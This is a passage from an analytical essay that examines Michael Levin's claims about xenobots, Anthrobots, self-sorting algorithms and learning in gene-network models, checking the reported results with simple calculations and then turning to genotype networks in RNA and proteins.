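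The swim bladder and the screwdriver show that what an organ can be used for depends on its surroundings, and that nobody can foresee all the surroundings it will have. They don't show that biology goes beyond computation, because the future uses of the lung may still have followed from the physical facts about the lung and everything around it. The difficulty of foreseeing an organ's surroundings is a reason to be modest about predicting the next hundred million years of evolution, but a much weaker reason to doubt that someone could predict what a patch of frog skin will do in a dish next week.

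Levin might welcome part of the objection, since a space that changes could gain new patterns as life evolves. But this would make his proposal less useful, because a map of the space drawn this year might be wrong about the constructs people build next year.

### Predicting a construct before anyone builds it

Resnik says on the podcast that a worthwhile explanation lets us predict what xenobots and other constructs will do. Levin agrees but doesn't think prediction is enough, because an AI system might correctly predict the behaviour of every new construct while nobody understood why the constructs behaved that way. His theory therefore has to predict behaviour correctly from the order of the patterns.

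Levin's group grows Anthrobots, which are small moving bodies, from human windpipe cells. Levin says they have four types of behaviour and that a good theory should explain why. To test a map of the space, someone could use it to predict the number and types of behaviour that a third tissue, one that nobody has used, will show, and publish the prediction before growing the tissue. Others could predict the same tissue's behaviour without the map. One might assume that the cells will keep doing what they did in the body, so a ball of cells with beating cilia will move. Another might simulate the cells, and a third might extrapolate statistically from earlier constructs. If they all predict that the ball will swim, and it does, the result does not favour the map over the other methods.

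We can measure the map's advantage over a rival account in bits. Suppose the map typically gives a probability of 1/2 to what the construct then does, and the best rival gives it 1/16. Specifying the result takes one bit with the map and four with the rival, so the map saves three bits per construct. But if describing the map itself takes a thousand more bits than describing the rival, the map gives a shorter total description only once 334 constructs have been tested. Few laboratories could grow and film that many different kinds by hand, though The Levin Lab lists a 2026 paper about a "robot scientist" that would make biological discoveries by itself.

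In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the gaps in his table of the elements to predict an undiscovered metal with a density about 5.9 times that of water. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered the metal, gallium, four years later and first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev told him to check, and he then got 5.9. A similar success for Levin's proposal would be excellent evidence that the forms of living things have an order, and it would answer the complaint that he has only renamed them.

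A correct prediction from the map wouldn't show that the order is non-physical. Nobody in 1875 knew why the periodic table worked, and the explanation turned out to be the arrangement of electrons in atoms. To support the claim that non-physical patterns influence bodies, an experiment would have to show cells doing something that the map had predicted and that the physical forces on them don't account for. Levin doesn't expect that result. He says the surprising behaviours he has found are all consistent with physics.

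## Living constructs with no history of selection

Most of the surprising behaviours that Levin cites come from small living bodies he and his collaborators made. The best known are the xenobots, although their makers don't agree on what the word means. Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues list each maker's definition in *Biological Robots*, and Blackiston himself avoids the word. The differences matter because a computer designed how the first xenobots moved, while nobody designed how the later ones swim.

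### Designed and undesigned movement

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, first used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that starts with random designs, then repeatedly tests them in simulation and replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. Each design was a body made of small blocks, some passive like skin and others contracting like heart muscle, and the program selected designs that travelled far.

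The researchers chose one design and built six copies of it by hand from frog cells. They stopped the cells from growing cilia, so only muscle could move the bodies. In 27 trials of ten minutes each, the bodies moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. In 22 trials with the same bodies turned upside down, the bodies travelled a much shorter distance, again as predicted. The movement therefore depended on the design, which did have a history of selection, though in a computer.

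These bodies did some things that were not in the design. The simulation treated the timing of the muscle contractions as random, but the real heart cells began to contract in step, which helped the bodies move. The bodies also closed up cuts. Heart cells beat together in any frog, and frog skin heals, so both abilities have a history in the cells, though not in the xenobots.

In *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues (2021) let cilia grow on their xenobots, which were balls of skin that swam without muscle or a designed shape. They also added a protein that changes colour permanently under one kind of light, so that a ball kept a record of exposure to that light. Of these two abilities, only the swimming bears on Levin's argument, because it was not engineered.

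### Making more xenobots

Xenobots push small particles into heaps as they swim. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) replaced the particles with loose cells from frog embryos, putting 12 xenobots in a dish with about 60,000 cells. The xenobots pushed some of the cells into piles, the cells in each pile stuck together, and over five days the piles with at least 50 cells grew into new swimming balls. The experimenters then moved the new balls to a fresh dish with more loose cells.

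Four of the five trials produced one new generation, and the fifth produced two. Each generation was smaller than the one before, until the balls were too small to swim. Loose cells left without any xenobots never formed a swimming ball.

The group used another evolutionary algorithm to find a better shape for the parents, a C whose opening traps loose cells. In three trials, real C-shaped xenobots averaged three generations, compared with 1.2 for the balls. But their offspring were ordinary balls that didn't inherit the C shape, so selection could not have improved it even if the process had continued. The offspring resemble ordinary xenobots because they consist of the same kind of cells, which round up and grow cilia no matter what pushes them together.

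Nobody had seen an animal or plant reproduce this way before, but it is less clear that reproducing this way is a competence. It worked with 25 to 150 loose cells per square millimetre, but the experimenters had to keep supplying the cells, and in simulation the ball-shaped xenobots couldn't do it in a cluttered dish. Better evidence of a competence would be a xenobot that made up for worse conditions, for example by returning to a pile that was still too small.

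### Swimming balls of human cells

The abilities of xenobots might depend on something peculiar to frogs or to embryos. To find out, Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues grew Anthrobots from adult human airway cells (*Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, 2023). In a gel, single cells each grew over two weeks into a hollow ball with cilia on the inside. The researchers then dissolved the gel and kept the balls in a liquid where they couldn't stick to anything. Within about a week, the cilia were on the outside. Of 2,281 balls, 1,127 began to move, and a drug that stops cilia from beating greatly reduced the movement.

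The group filmed about 200 moving Anthrobots for five hours and cut the paths into 30-second pieces, which a computer sorted into four types: circular, straight, curved and mixed. An Anthrobot that was circling was still circling in the next 30 seconds 92 per cent of the time and almost never switched directly to a straight line.

These are the four types of behaviour that Levin wants a theory to explain, and simple mechanics goes a long way. Water stops an object this small almost as soon as nothing is pushing it. If its cilia keep beating in the same way, it therefore moves at a steady speed $v$ and turns at a steady rate $\omega$ (in radians per second). On the flat floor of a dish, its path is a circle of radius

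$$R = \frac{v}{\omega}$$

The circular, curved and straight types of Anthrobot movement are the same motion with different rates of turning. An Anthrobot moving at 20 micrometres a second would complete a circle about 0.4 millimetres across every minute if it turned by 6 degrees a second. If it turned by only a tenth of a degree a second, its direction would change by 3 degrees in half a minute, and its path would look straight. The mixed type seems to be mostly a transition between the others, since it lasted into the next 30 seconds only 40 per cent of the time.

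The rate of turning presumably depends on where the cilia are. Gumuskaya and colleagues mapped the shape and cilia of about 350 Anthrobots. Those that stayed in place were mostly small, smooth balls with cilia all over, whose pushes would tend to cancel out. Of those that circled, 88 per cent belonged to a body type with cilia concentrated on one side. However, the researchers compared paths with body types in only about 30 travelling Anthrobots, and they have not yet tested whether moving the cilia changes the path. The formula also doesn't explain why the rates of turning fall into clusters instead of spreading out evenly.

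Xenobots move in similar ways, and one that is circling is even more likely to keep circling. Gumuskaya and colleagues take this resemblance between human and frog constructs as a sign that general laws of form matter as well as genes. They seem to be right, and $R = v/\omega$ may be one of those laws, since it applies to any small body that pushes itself steadily through water.

The group's most surprising result is harder to explain. They grew sheets of human nerve cells, scratched a gap in each, and laid a clump of fused Anthrobots across the gap. In five of ten attempts, the clump stayed attached to both sides for three days, and in all five, nerve cells grew across the gap beneath it as densely as in the undamaged sheet. The rest of the scratch stayed open. A piece of agarose, a seaweed jelly, did not have this effect.

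The agarose result shows that an object lying on the gap isn't enough to produce the effect. But the clump may not have to be an Anthrobot, because living cells release many substances and other kinds of cell might have had the same effect. A clump of airway cells that had never formed an Anthrobot would be a useful comparison. The cause is still unknown, and Gumuskaya and colleagues think no existing model could have predicted the effect.

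### New genes and new neurons

Frog cells removed from the embryo also use their genes differently. Pai and colleagues compared three pooled samples of 50 xenobots each with three samples of ten embryos of the same age, and found 1,962 gene transcripts that were much more abundant in the xenobots. Some of this difference was expected, because a xenobot is all skin and an embryo is not. The researchers therefore removed every gene they knew to be active in embryonic skin and matched the rest to human genes, which left 537. Their skin data came from younger embryos, so a few ordinary skin genes may still be on the list.

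Several of the 537 help ears to detect sound, so the researchers vibrated seven xenobots 300 times a second for ten minutes. The xenobots swam faster and in straighter lines, then went back to circling when the vibration stopped. Nine immature xenobots without cilia didn't move at all, so the vibration wasn't simply shaking the xenobots around.

Five embryos that were gliding on their cilia didn't respond to the vibration either. This suggests that vibration has no direct mechanical effect on beating cilia. But the researchers had stopped the embryos from using their muscles by treating them with tricaine, a drug that also blocks sensory responses, so untreated embryos may be able to sense the vibration too.

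Gene activity varied more between the xenobot samples than between the embryo samples. Pai and colleagues suggest that the cells were trying out different ways of coping with an unfamiliar situation. But each sample combined 50 xenobots, so the comparison can't show how much individual xenobots differ, and there were only three samples.

In 2026 the same laboratory implanted immature nerve cells in patches of frog skin, where they grew into mature neurons (Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues, *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*). According to the Wyss Institute's *Toward autonomous self organizing biological robots with a nervous system*, these "neurobots" were longer and more active than constructs without neurons and moved in more complex ways. IFLScience's *Robots made from living cells get upgraded with their very own nervous systems* reports that Levin told the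 institute the work addresses whether a nervous system can develop at all in a setting that natural selection didn't produce. Apparently it can, but more complex movement isn't necessarily more capable, and finding out whether the neurons give a neurobot any new competence would require testing it on a task.

### Other heads, and eyes on tails

Two older experiments changed what an animal's body does without changing its genome. In 2015 Maya Emmons-Bell and others in Levin's group cut the heads off flatworms from a species with triangular heads and treated them with a chemical that blocks the channels between neighbouring cells. Some worms grew rounded or flattened heads like those of other species. The shape of the brain and the distribution of stem cells also changed, as Levin says in his symposium talk.

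These worms grew heads like those of other species without needing those species' genes. But the head shapes have a history, because flatworms with such heads have lived and bred for a very long time. All these species descend from a common ancestor and may share machinery with a few settings, each producing a different head. The new heads also returned to the usual triangle within several weeks, while the two-headed worms in Levin's other experiment kept both heads. Levin adds that his group can produce shapes that match no known species, and those are better examples of forms without a history.

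In 2013 Blackiston and Levin removed the eyes of frog embryos and grafted an eye onto the tail of each. They later gave the tadpoles mild shocks under red light, and some learned to avoid the light. The nerves from the grafted eyes had grown into the trunk rather than directly to the brain. In a 2017 follow-up, a drug that acts on serotonin receptors made these nerves branch more, and a larger share of the tadpoles learned.

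The tadpoles' ancestors had eyes, though never on the tail, and brains that could learn from unfamiliar signals. If selection favoured brains that don't need every signal to arrive by a fixed route, the ability to learn to use a misplaced eye could be a by-product. Only some of the tadpoles learned to use the eye, which fits this explanation. It doesn't explain how the brain distinguishes the eye's signals from the other signals that reach it through the trunk.

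### The argument from cost

Levin's main argument from these constructs is about who paid for them. As he puts it in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, we know when life paid the "computational cost" of an ordinary frog, which was during the ages in which selection tried out genomes against the environment. He then asks when anyone paid for the xenobot. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A body with specific abilities is one possibility among very many, so finding it takes work.
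2. For ordinary animals, selection did the work.
3. Selection never acted on xenobots, and nobody designed the ones that swim with cilia.
4. So the usual account leaves out some of the work of finding them.

The weak point is the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. Selection acted on the cells that make up xenobots, though never on xenobots themselves, and that earlier selection may explain nearly all of what xenobots can do.

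We can make this more exact by treating the cost as the cost of a search. If each random attempt has a probability $p$ of success, it takes $1/p$ attempts on average, and $\log_2(1/p)$ measures the difficulty in bits. Call the cilia, the adhesion and the other necessary abilities of the cells the *tools*. A ball swims only if it has the tools and they work together, so

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{tools and swimming})} = \log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{tools})} + \log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{swimming} \mid \text{tools})}$$

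The first term on the right is enormous, and it reflects a search that selection carried out over hundreds of millions of years. The second depends on how often cells that already have the tools produce a swimmer. For the Anthrobots, 1,127 of 2,281 balls moved, so we can estimate the second term as $\log_2(2281/1127)$, or about 1 bit. The experimenters also had to search for the right gel and liquid themselves.

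Xenobots also heal, respond to vibration and gather loose cells, and Levin might cite these abilities in reply. But an ability that nearly every ball of these cells has adds little to the improbability that must be explained, however impressive it looks. To show that something was missing, he would need an ability that is very improbable even for cells with these tools in these surroundings, yet turns up reliably. The closing of the gap in the nerve cells might be a candidate, but nobody knows how improbable it was.

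He could also ask why the second term is so small. That is a good question about what the tools do when someone combines them.

### The by-product account, step by step

On the by-product account, selection favoured cells that stick together, grow cilia and close wounds, and those same abilities produce a different result in a dish. Levin's side accepts part of this. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* describes the frog genome as containing the "seeds" of both tadpoles and xenobots. The two sides disagree about whether the cells' ordinary abilities, in new surroundings, are enough to explain xenobots.

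Making new xenobots is a good test, because it combines most of the others:

| Step | What accounts for it | What is still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A patch of skin closes into a ball | The cells stick together, and surface tension rounds them up as it does a drop | Little, at this level of detail |
| The ball grows cilia | Frog skin cells normally grow them | Why xenobots have more than twice the embryo's density of ciliated cells |
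| The ball swims | The cilia push water one way, so the ball goes the other way | How the cilia come to push harder in one direction overall |
| Loose cells end up in piles | Moving balls bump into them | Little, since a physics simulation reproduces it |
| The piles hold together | The same adhesion as in the first step | Little |
| A pile becomes a new swimmer | The same development as in the first two steps | Why it takes at least 50 cells |

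The swimming is less novel than it looks. The embryos in the vibration experiment were already gliding on their cilia, so a frog moves this way before it becomes a tadpole with a working tail. Cilia that push water past a body held in place will move the body once it is free. Gathering cells needs no ability beyond this swimming, because xenobots also gather plastic particles, which can't grow into anything.

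The simulation that found the C shape contained moving bodies and cells that stick, and nothing in it represented an aim of reproducing. Kriegman and colleagues used it to predict which parents would build larger piles, and experiments with real xenobots confirmed the prediction. But the program counted any pile above a certain size as a new xenobot, so it explains how the piles form and assumes that they will develop.

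The right-hand column contains real but ordinary gaps in the biology. A biologist could investigate the direction of the cilia, for example, by changing how the cells signal to one another. The response to vibration is a larger gap. Frogs have ears, so selection could have favoured the genes involved, and coral larvae use cilia to respond to sound without a nervous system. But nobody knows why separating the cells from the embryo turns these genes on, or how the genes affect swimming, and the by-product account didn't predict that they would affect it.

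### Does this cut traits loose from their history?

Levin objects to the by-product account because evolutionary theory is supposed to tie a creature's features closely to its past. He says on the podcast that if the frog's history also happened to produce "this whole completely different other thing", something is wrong with the explanation.

But selection acts on what an organism does in the surroundings it meets, and the resulting parts will do something in other surroundings too. Moths circle street lamps, although they evolved long before lamps existed. High-speed films that Samuel Fabian and others published in 2024 suggest why. Flying insects keep their backs towards the brightest light, which at night used to be the sky and showed them which way was up. Near a lamp, the same reflex steers them around it. The history explains the reflex, and the reflex and the lamp together explain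 why the moth circles instead of flying past. This explanation is quite specific, even though no moth's ancestors gained anything from circling.

Levin is right to criticize a vaguer version of the by-product account. Saying only that the xenobot's abilities "came along with" the frog's excludes nothing, because the same could be said of any ability. A useful version has to name the parts the xenobot uses and accept the predictions that follow. It predicts, for instance, that a ball of skin without cilia or muscle won't swim, and the experiments with cilia-blocking drugs and immature xenobots are consistent with this. It would count against the account if constructs reliably did something that required a part with no use in frogs or their ancestors. None of the experiments so far has found such a part.

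Nobody can list everything that a frog cell can do. Levin says that in biology "there's always more mechanisms you haven't found yet", so a critic can always attribute a surprising ability to an undiscovered mechanism. He therefore doesn't rest the case for Platonism on xenobots and has turned to very short computer programs, where he can see every step and measure the computation each one takes.

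## Unprogrammed behaviour in sorting algorithms and gene-network models

Levin studies programs that sort lists of numbers because computer science students have written them for decades and nobody thinks they have undiscovered parts. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) looked for abilities that nobody had written into these programs. They also treated sorting as a simple model of an embryo, whose organs must end up in the right order from head to tail.

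### Numbers that sort themselves

An ordinary sorting program works through the whole list and decides which numbers to swap. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each of a hundred numbers its own copy of a rule, and ran all the copies at once with nothing coordinating them. They based three rules on well-known sorting methods:

- **Bubble:** a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
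- **Insertion:** a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, but only once everything to its left is in order.
- **Selection:** each number has a target position, which starts at the far left. If the number is smaller than the one at its target, the two swap. If it is larger, its target moves one place to the right.

All three rules sorted the numbers. Zhang and colleagues then froze up to three numbers in each array. Some frozen numbers couldn't start a swap but could still take part in one, and others couldn't move at all. None of the rules checks whether a swap has worked, so none contains instructions for dealing with a frozen number. With the same numbers frozen, the self-sorting arrays ended up with fewer errors than the arrays sorted by ordinary programs.

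### Steps that look like detours

William James observed that if a card covers the poles of a magnet, iron filings stay pressed against the card, while Romeo would find a way past a wall to reach Juliet. Zhang and colleagues use the term *delayed gratification* for moving away from a goal to get closer to it later. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, Levin mentions this ability as an example of the more mind-like patterns he thinks the Platonic space contains.

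The study measures progress by *sortedness*, the percentage of numbers that are larger than the number just before them. If sortedness falls and then rises again, the score for delayed gratification is

$$D = \frac{\text{rise} - \text{fall}}{\text{fall}}$$

The Bubble rule's average score was 0.24 with no frozen numbers, and 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. Insertion's score rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection scored highest, but freezing numbers had no clear effect on its score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Bubble and Insertion go backwards more when there are obstacles, and so aren't wandering at random.

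A list of four numbers shows what the score measures. Here the Bubble rule sorts 2, 4, 1, 3 with nothing frozen:

| List | Neighbouring pairs in order | Pairs out of order anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

Sortedness falls by one pair and then rises by two, so the score is $(2-1)/1 = 1$. But the first swap was the only one the rule allowed, because 4 and 1 were the only neighbours in the wrong order. It also made progress by the measure in the last column. Swapping two neighbours doesn't change the order of any other pair, so each swap reduces the number of pairs out of order by exactly one. The list started with three such pairs, so neighbour swaps couldn't have sorted it in fewer than three steps. The program took the shortest possible route and can't have made a detour.

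Dips like this should be common. Suppose a swap turns $a, b, c, d$ into $a, c, b, d$, where $b$ is larger than $c$. Sortedness falls only if $a$ and $d$ are both between $c$ and $b$ in size, which happens one time in six when the numbers are in random order.

The study's swap counts fit this account. A hundred numbers form 4,950 pairs, and about half are out of order after shuffling, so sorting by neighbour swaps should take about 2,475 swaps. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 2,449 for Bubble, 2,483 for Insertion and 2,476 for a mixture of the two. The differences are no bigger than chance would produce. Selection needed only about 1,096 swaps, because a swap between distant numbers can correct several pairs at once.

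Freezing some of the numbers doesn't change the argument, since every successful neighbour swap still corrects one pair. The score $D$ rises as more numbers are frozen, which needs an explanation. But $D$ is a ratio that goes up if the falls get smaller or the recoveries get larger, so a higher score doesn't show that the program went backwards more often.

### Whether anything gets past a frozen number

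Under the Bubble rule, a number can swap only with its neighbours, so it can never get past a number that is frozen in place. One frozen number therefore divides the array into two parts, which the rule sorts separately. The largest number on the left ends up just before the frozen number and is usually larger than it. The smallest number on the right ends up just after it and is usually smaller. On average, there should therefore be nearly two places where a number is smaller than the one before it.

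We can work out the average. If there are $k$ numbers to the left of the frozen one, the chance that it is larger than all of them is $1/(k+1)$, and the same holds on the right. Averaged over all hundred positions, the expected number of errors is

$$2\left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100}\frac{1}{k}\right) \approx 1.90$$

Zhang and colleagues found 1.91 errors with one immovable number, 3.72 with two and 5.37 with three. This is what we would expect if no number ever got round an immovable one, which would give about 3.67 errors with two immovable numbers and 5.35 with three.

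Selection does get numbers past an obstacle, because it swaps them over long distances. The other 99 numbers should end up in order around the frozen one, leaving about one error for each frozen number. The study found 1.0, 1.96 and 2.91 errors with one, two and three frozen numbers. But Selection is the rule whose score showed no clear response to freezing. Bubble's score did respond, although Bubble can't move numbers past an immovable one, so the score doesn't measure an ability to go round obstacles.

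Sorting is a competence, since the rules produce an ordered list from any starting order, but people designed the rules to do that. The dips in sortedness don't show that the program has another competence that nobody designed.

### Why numbers with the same rule cluster

The more surprising result came from arrays in which the numbers followed different rules. Zhang and colleagues assigned the rules at random, and no rule depended on which rules the other numbers followed. With two rules, neighbours shared a rule about half the time at the start, more often during sorting, and about half the time again once the numbers were in order.

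As a control, they gave the numbers two labels but the same rule. These are the highest values they report:

| Rules in the array | Peak with different rules | Peak in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and Selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and Insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Selection and Insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The control peaks are well above 0.5, although a figure caption in the paper describes the controls as staying near 50 per cent. Both can be true because the share of matching neighbours varies by chance within a single run, so its highest point will be above a half even if the average over many runs stays flat. If the peaks for the mixed arrays are also averages of single-run peaks, we should compare them with the control peaks, and the clustering adds between 0.04 and 0.12. An array with all three rules reached 0.62, but this is hard to interpret because the paper gives a starting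 value of a half for every mixture, while neighbours should match only a third of the time when three rules are assigned at random.

Differences in how the rules move numbers could produce clusters. Selection moves small numbers to the left end in a few long jumps, while Insertion moves them one place at a time and makes them wait until everything to their left is in order. Early in a run, numbers following Selection would therefore collect on the left and push the others to the right. If a share $p$ of the numbers in the left half follow Selection, and a share $1-p$ of those in the right half do, then neighbours match with a probability of about

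$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With an 80:20 split this is 0.68, even though neighbours within each half are still matched at random. Plotting the positions of each rule's numbers during a run would test this explanation.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used only the values 1 to 10, with ten copies of each, so that a sorted array could still contain clusters of elements following the same rule. When Selection was mixed with Bubble or Insertion, the clusters lasted until the end, with about 65 to 71 per cent of neighbours following the same rule. The clusters didn't last when Bubble was mixed with Insertion, which needs almost the same number of swaps. These results support Zhang and colleagues' view that differences in efficiency can explain the clustering.

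The rules don't swap equal numbers, so copies of the same value will often stay in the order they arrived. If every copy following Selection arrived first, each group of ten would contain about five numbers following Selection and then five following the other rule, and 80 of the 99 neighbouring pairs (81 per cent) would match. The measured values are what we might expect if Selection's copies usually, but not always, arrived first.

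Zhang and colleagues suggest that the clustering may aim for a particular value, such as 0.69. Ending up near the same value each time isn't enough to show this. In a well-shuffled pack of cards, about half of the neighbouring cards match in colour every time, though nothing is aiming for that result. A better test could be to break up the clusters during a run and see whether they re-form in ways that the ordinary movements of the numbers don't predict.

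### Predictable neighbours and shorter descriptions

Levin has suggested that numbers might prefer neighbours with the same rule because such neighbours are more predictable, an idea he discusses in the Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*. Friston, a neuroscientist with a general theory of systems that reduce surprise, thinks the sorting could perhaps be described as minimising some quantity that depends only on neighbours. He says that such a process can then be interpreted as making inferences, but that this interpretation isn't needed to simulate it. Levin's idea remains a hypothesis, and the difference in how the rules move numbers already accounts for much of the evidence.

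Goldstein points out that clusters make the array shorter to describe, because we can say "the next five follow Selection" instead of listing them one by one. He asks whether the array as a whole tends towards shorter descriptions. The saving is small. If 69 per cent of neighbours match, it takes about 89 bits to record which of two rules each of the hundred numbers follows, instead of 100. Recording the order of the shuffled numbers takes

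$$\log_2(100!) \approx 525 \text{ bits}$$

and that cost disappears when they are sorted. By then the 11 bits saved by clustering have also gone, because the rules are in random order again. Sorting does make the array simpler to describe, but this is what people designed it to do.

In March 2026, vladiim argued in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, drawing on a podcast by Brett Hall, that the study had changed its subject, because once every number acts on its own rule, the familiar algorithms become a different kind of system, one known to produce unexpected patterns. This is right about the clustering, which an ordinary sorting program couldn't show because it follows only one rule. But vladiim also says that agents with different strategies will of course separate. That overgeneralizes, because Bubble and Insertion are different strategies and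 barely separated more than their control did. To predict how much the numbers will cluster, we need to know how each rule moves them.

Zhang and colleagues use the clustering to make a prediction about animals. They expect that if experimenters mix stem cells from two flatworm species in one body, the tissue will form patches that each have the identity of one species, even if the cells don't differ in how they stick together. Levin wants theories to make this kind of prediction. However, patches could also form because dividing cells leave their offspring beside them, so the experimenters would have to rule this out.

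### Gene networks that learn

Levin's other main example is learning in models of gene networks. Pavlov's dogs salivated at food, and after repeatedly hearing a sound at mealtimes, they salivated at the sound alone. A modelled network can learn a similar association without changing its connections.

Suppose $U$ is a stimulus that always turns on a response $R$, and $C$ is a stimulus that at first has no effect. A gene $M$ turns on when both stimuli are present, and then keeps itself on:

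$$M_{t+1} = M_t \text{ or } (U_t \text{ and } C_t)$$

$$R_{t+1} = U_t \text{ or } (C_t \text{ and } M_t)$$

Before training, $M$ is off, so $C$ alone does nothing. When $U$ and $C$ are presented together, $M$ turns on and stays on, and from then on $C$ alone turns on the response. Presenting them at separate times wouldn't have this effect, so the network has learned an association. It can do this because $M$ activates itself, forming a loop with two steady states like those in the rings of genes.

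In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022) looked for this and four other kinds of memory in 35 published models of genes, proteins and other molecules in cells. Activity in these models could vary continuously instead of being just on or off. They tried every way of choosing one molecule as $U$, another as $C$ and a third as $R$. They kept only the choices in which $U$ affected the response and $C$ did not, then stimulated the molecules and checked for a lasting change in the response.

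The researchers found some kind of memory in all but four of the models, and three of those four had fewer than four molecules. But a network of ten molecules offers $10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$ choices, so the share of choices that produce a memory is more informative than whether any of them does. The memories were fairly robust, and 83 per cent of the models kept theirs when the researchers added random noise. Over long periods, though, 12 of the 30 networks with the simplest kind of memory lost more than half of it.

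Biswas and colleagues generated 500 random networks, with ten molecules each and similar numbers and arrangements of connections, to test whether any network would do as well. Most kinds of memory were less common in these networks, and many more choices showed no memory at all. Adding or removing connections also destroyed their memories more easily. The random networks were better at keeping two associations trained at the same time. Roughly half of them could do this, compared with only two of the published models.

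On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Levin says that "even random genetic regulatory networks can do associative learning", so associative learning doesn't need evolution. That is consistent with these results if he means that some random networks can learn this way. But Biswas and colleagues, including Levin, conclude that the general behaviour of networks doesn't fully explain how well biological networks learn. The ability of some random networks to learn therefore doesn't rule out a role for evolution in the networks that cells have. If selection made memory more common or more robust, evolution explains part of what those networks can do.

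The comparison is inconclusive. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2026) warns that there are still few well-tested models of real gene networks, and that researchers may be more likely to publish the ones with interesting properties. Part of the difference from random networks could therefore come from this selection. It would also help to match the random networks by the number and type of their feedback loops. Biswas and colleagues did not do this, although they suggest that loops may be one source of memory.

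Other researchers have asked which connections produce learning in gene networks. In 2013, *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* described a model of associative learning inspired by the similarities between gene networks and networks of neurons. It compares heat or a toxic chemical to the pain used in training an animal. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) presents some small genetic circuits that respond less to a repeated stimulus and others that respond more. Adding one repressing connection to a circuit of the second type makes its response grow and then fade. People who use these models can therefore say much more about why some networks learn than that they "just do", and can use what they know about one circuit to design the next.

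Levin's group has also studied how learning changes the network as a whole. *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence* (Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin, 2025) reports that training raises a measure of causal emergence. This increase follows from the same equations as the learning, so it isn't evidence of a further influence on the network. A follow-up, *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* (2025), found that further stimuli can erase a memory without altering the network's connections, which might eventually help doctors when a drug stops working after repeated use.

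### Is any of the computation free?

Levin suspects that systems like these give us "free compute", and says his group is trying to measure how much. The idea is that the steps that sort the numbers also produce the clustering, although no step is devoted to it. Whether the clustering is free depends on which resources we count and what we consider a result.

When Zhang and colleagues counted only swaps, self-sorting Bubble and Insertion needed about as many as the ordinary programs, while self-sorting Selection needed 11 times as many. When they also counted comparisons, self-sorting Bubble took about two-thirds as many steps as the ordinary version and Insertion about half. They think this is because numbers stop making comparisons once they are in the right place, which is an ordinary explanation for the saving. The count leaves out the computation needed to run a hundred copies of a rule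 at once. The Insertion rule also depends on whether everything to a number's left is in order, which takes further work if it has to be checked.

A comparison between two numbers has two possible outcomes, so it gives at most one bit of information. Identifying the order of a hundred shuffled numbers takes about 525 bits, so any method that relies only on comparisons needs at least about 525 of them on average. If an array reliably sorted itself with fewer, and nothing else supplied information about the order, it would have done some computation that its comparisons couldn't account for. None of the self-sorting arrays came close to using so few. Even Selection made about 1,096 swaps, each of which required a comparison.

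The clustering requires no more computation than the sorting, because the same swaps produce both. Each arrangement of the numbers determines what share of neighbours have the same rule, just as it determines the sum of the first ten numbers. Finding that share takes a further calculation, which the researchers did themselves in the experiment.

A by-product like this can be useful to someone who needs the numbers grouped by rule as well as sorted, because one program does both and saves a separate step. In that sense the clustering might be a free lunch, like the third angle of a triangle. But the saving arises because both results depend on the same steps, so we don't need another source to explain it. Zhang and colleagues write that "there is no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules in some way. They add that we often notice such effects only after they have happened and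 need better ways to predict them. Such prediction is possible for sorting, because we can work out the numbers of swaps and errors to within a few per cent without running the program.

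## Why some forms are likelier than others in evolution and in neural networks

We needed the details of each rule to predict how the sorting arrays behave. Some biologists and physicists have looked for predictions that need far less detail and apply to both molecules and neural networks. They began by asking where evolution gets its new forms, since natural selection can spread a useful form only after a mutation has produced it. Nautilus' *The Strange Inevitability of Evolution* quotes the botanist Hugo de Vries, who complained in 1905 that selection can't explain "the arrival of the fittest". The evolutionary biologist Andreas Wagner took the title of his 2014 book from that phrase.

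### Genotype networks

RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, written A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself, and some of its units form bonds: A with U, G with C and, more weakly, G with U. The pattern of bonds gives the molecule its basic shape, which a computer can predict fairly well from the sequence. A chain of 55 units has $4^{55}$ possible sequences, or about $1.3 \times 10^{33}$, but only about $10^{13}$ possible shapes, so on average more than $10^{20}$ sequences fold into each shape.

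Many of these sequences are a single mutation apart. Suppose a G bonds with a C. If the C mutates to U, the G still bonds with it, and if the G then mutates to A, the new pair also bonds. Both units have changed without breaking the bond. Wagner uses the term *genotype network* for a set of sequences that share a form and are connected by single changes. A shape can have several separate networks, because no series of single changes can turn a G–C pair into a C–G pair without breaking the bond.

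Proteins have even more possibilities. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a protein of 100 amino acids has $20^{100}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{130}$. The globins of plants and animals differ in most of their amino acids, yet they fold nearly the same way and bind oxygen.

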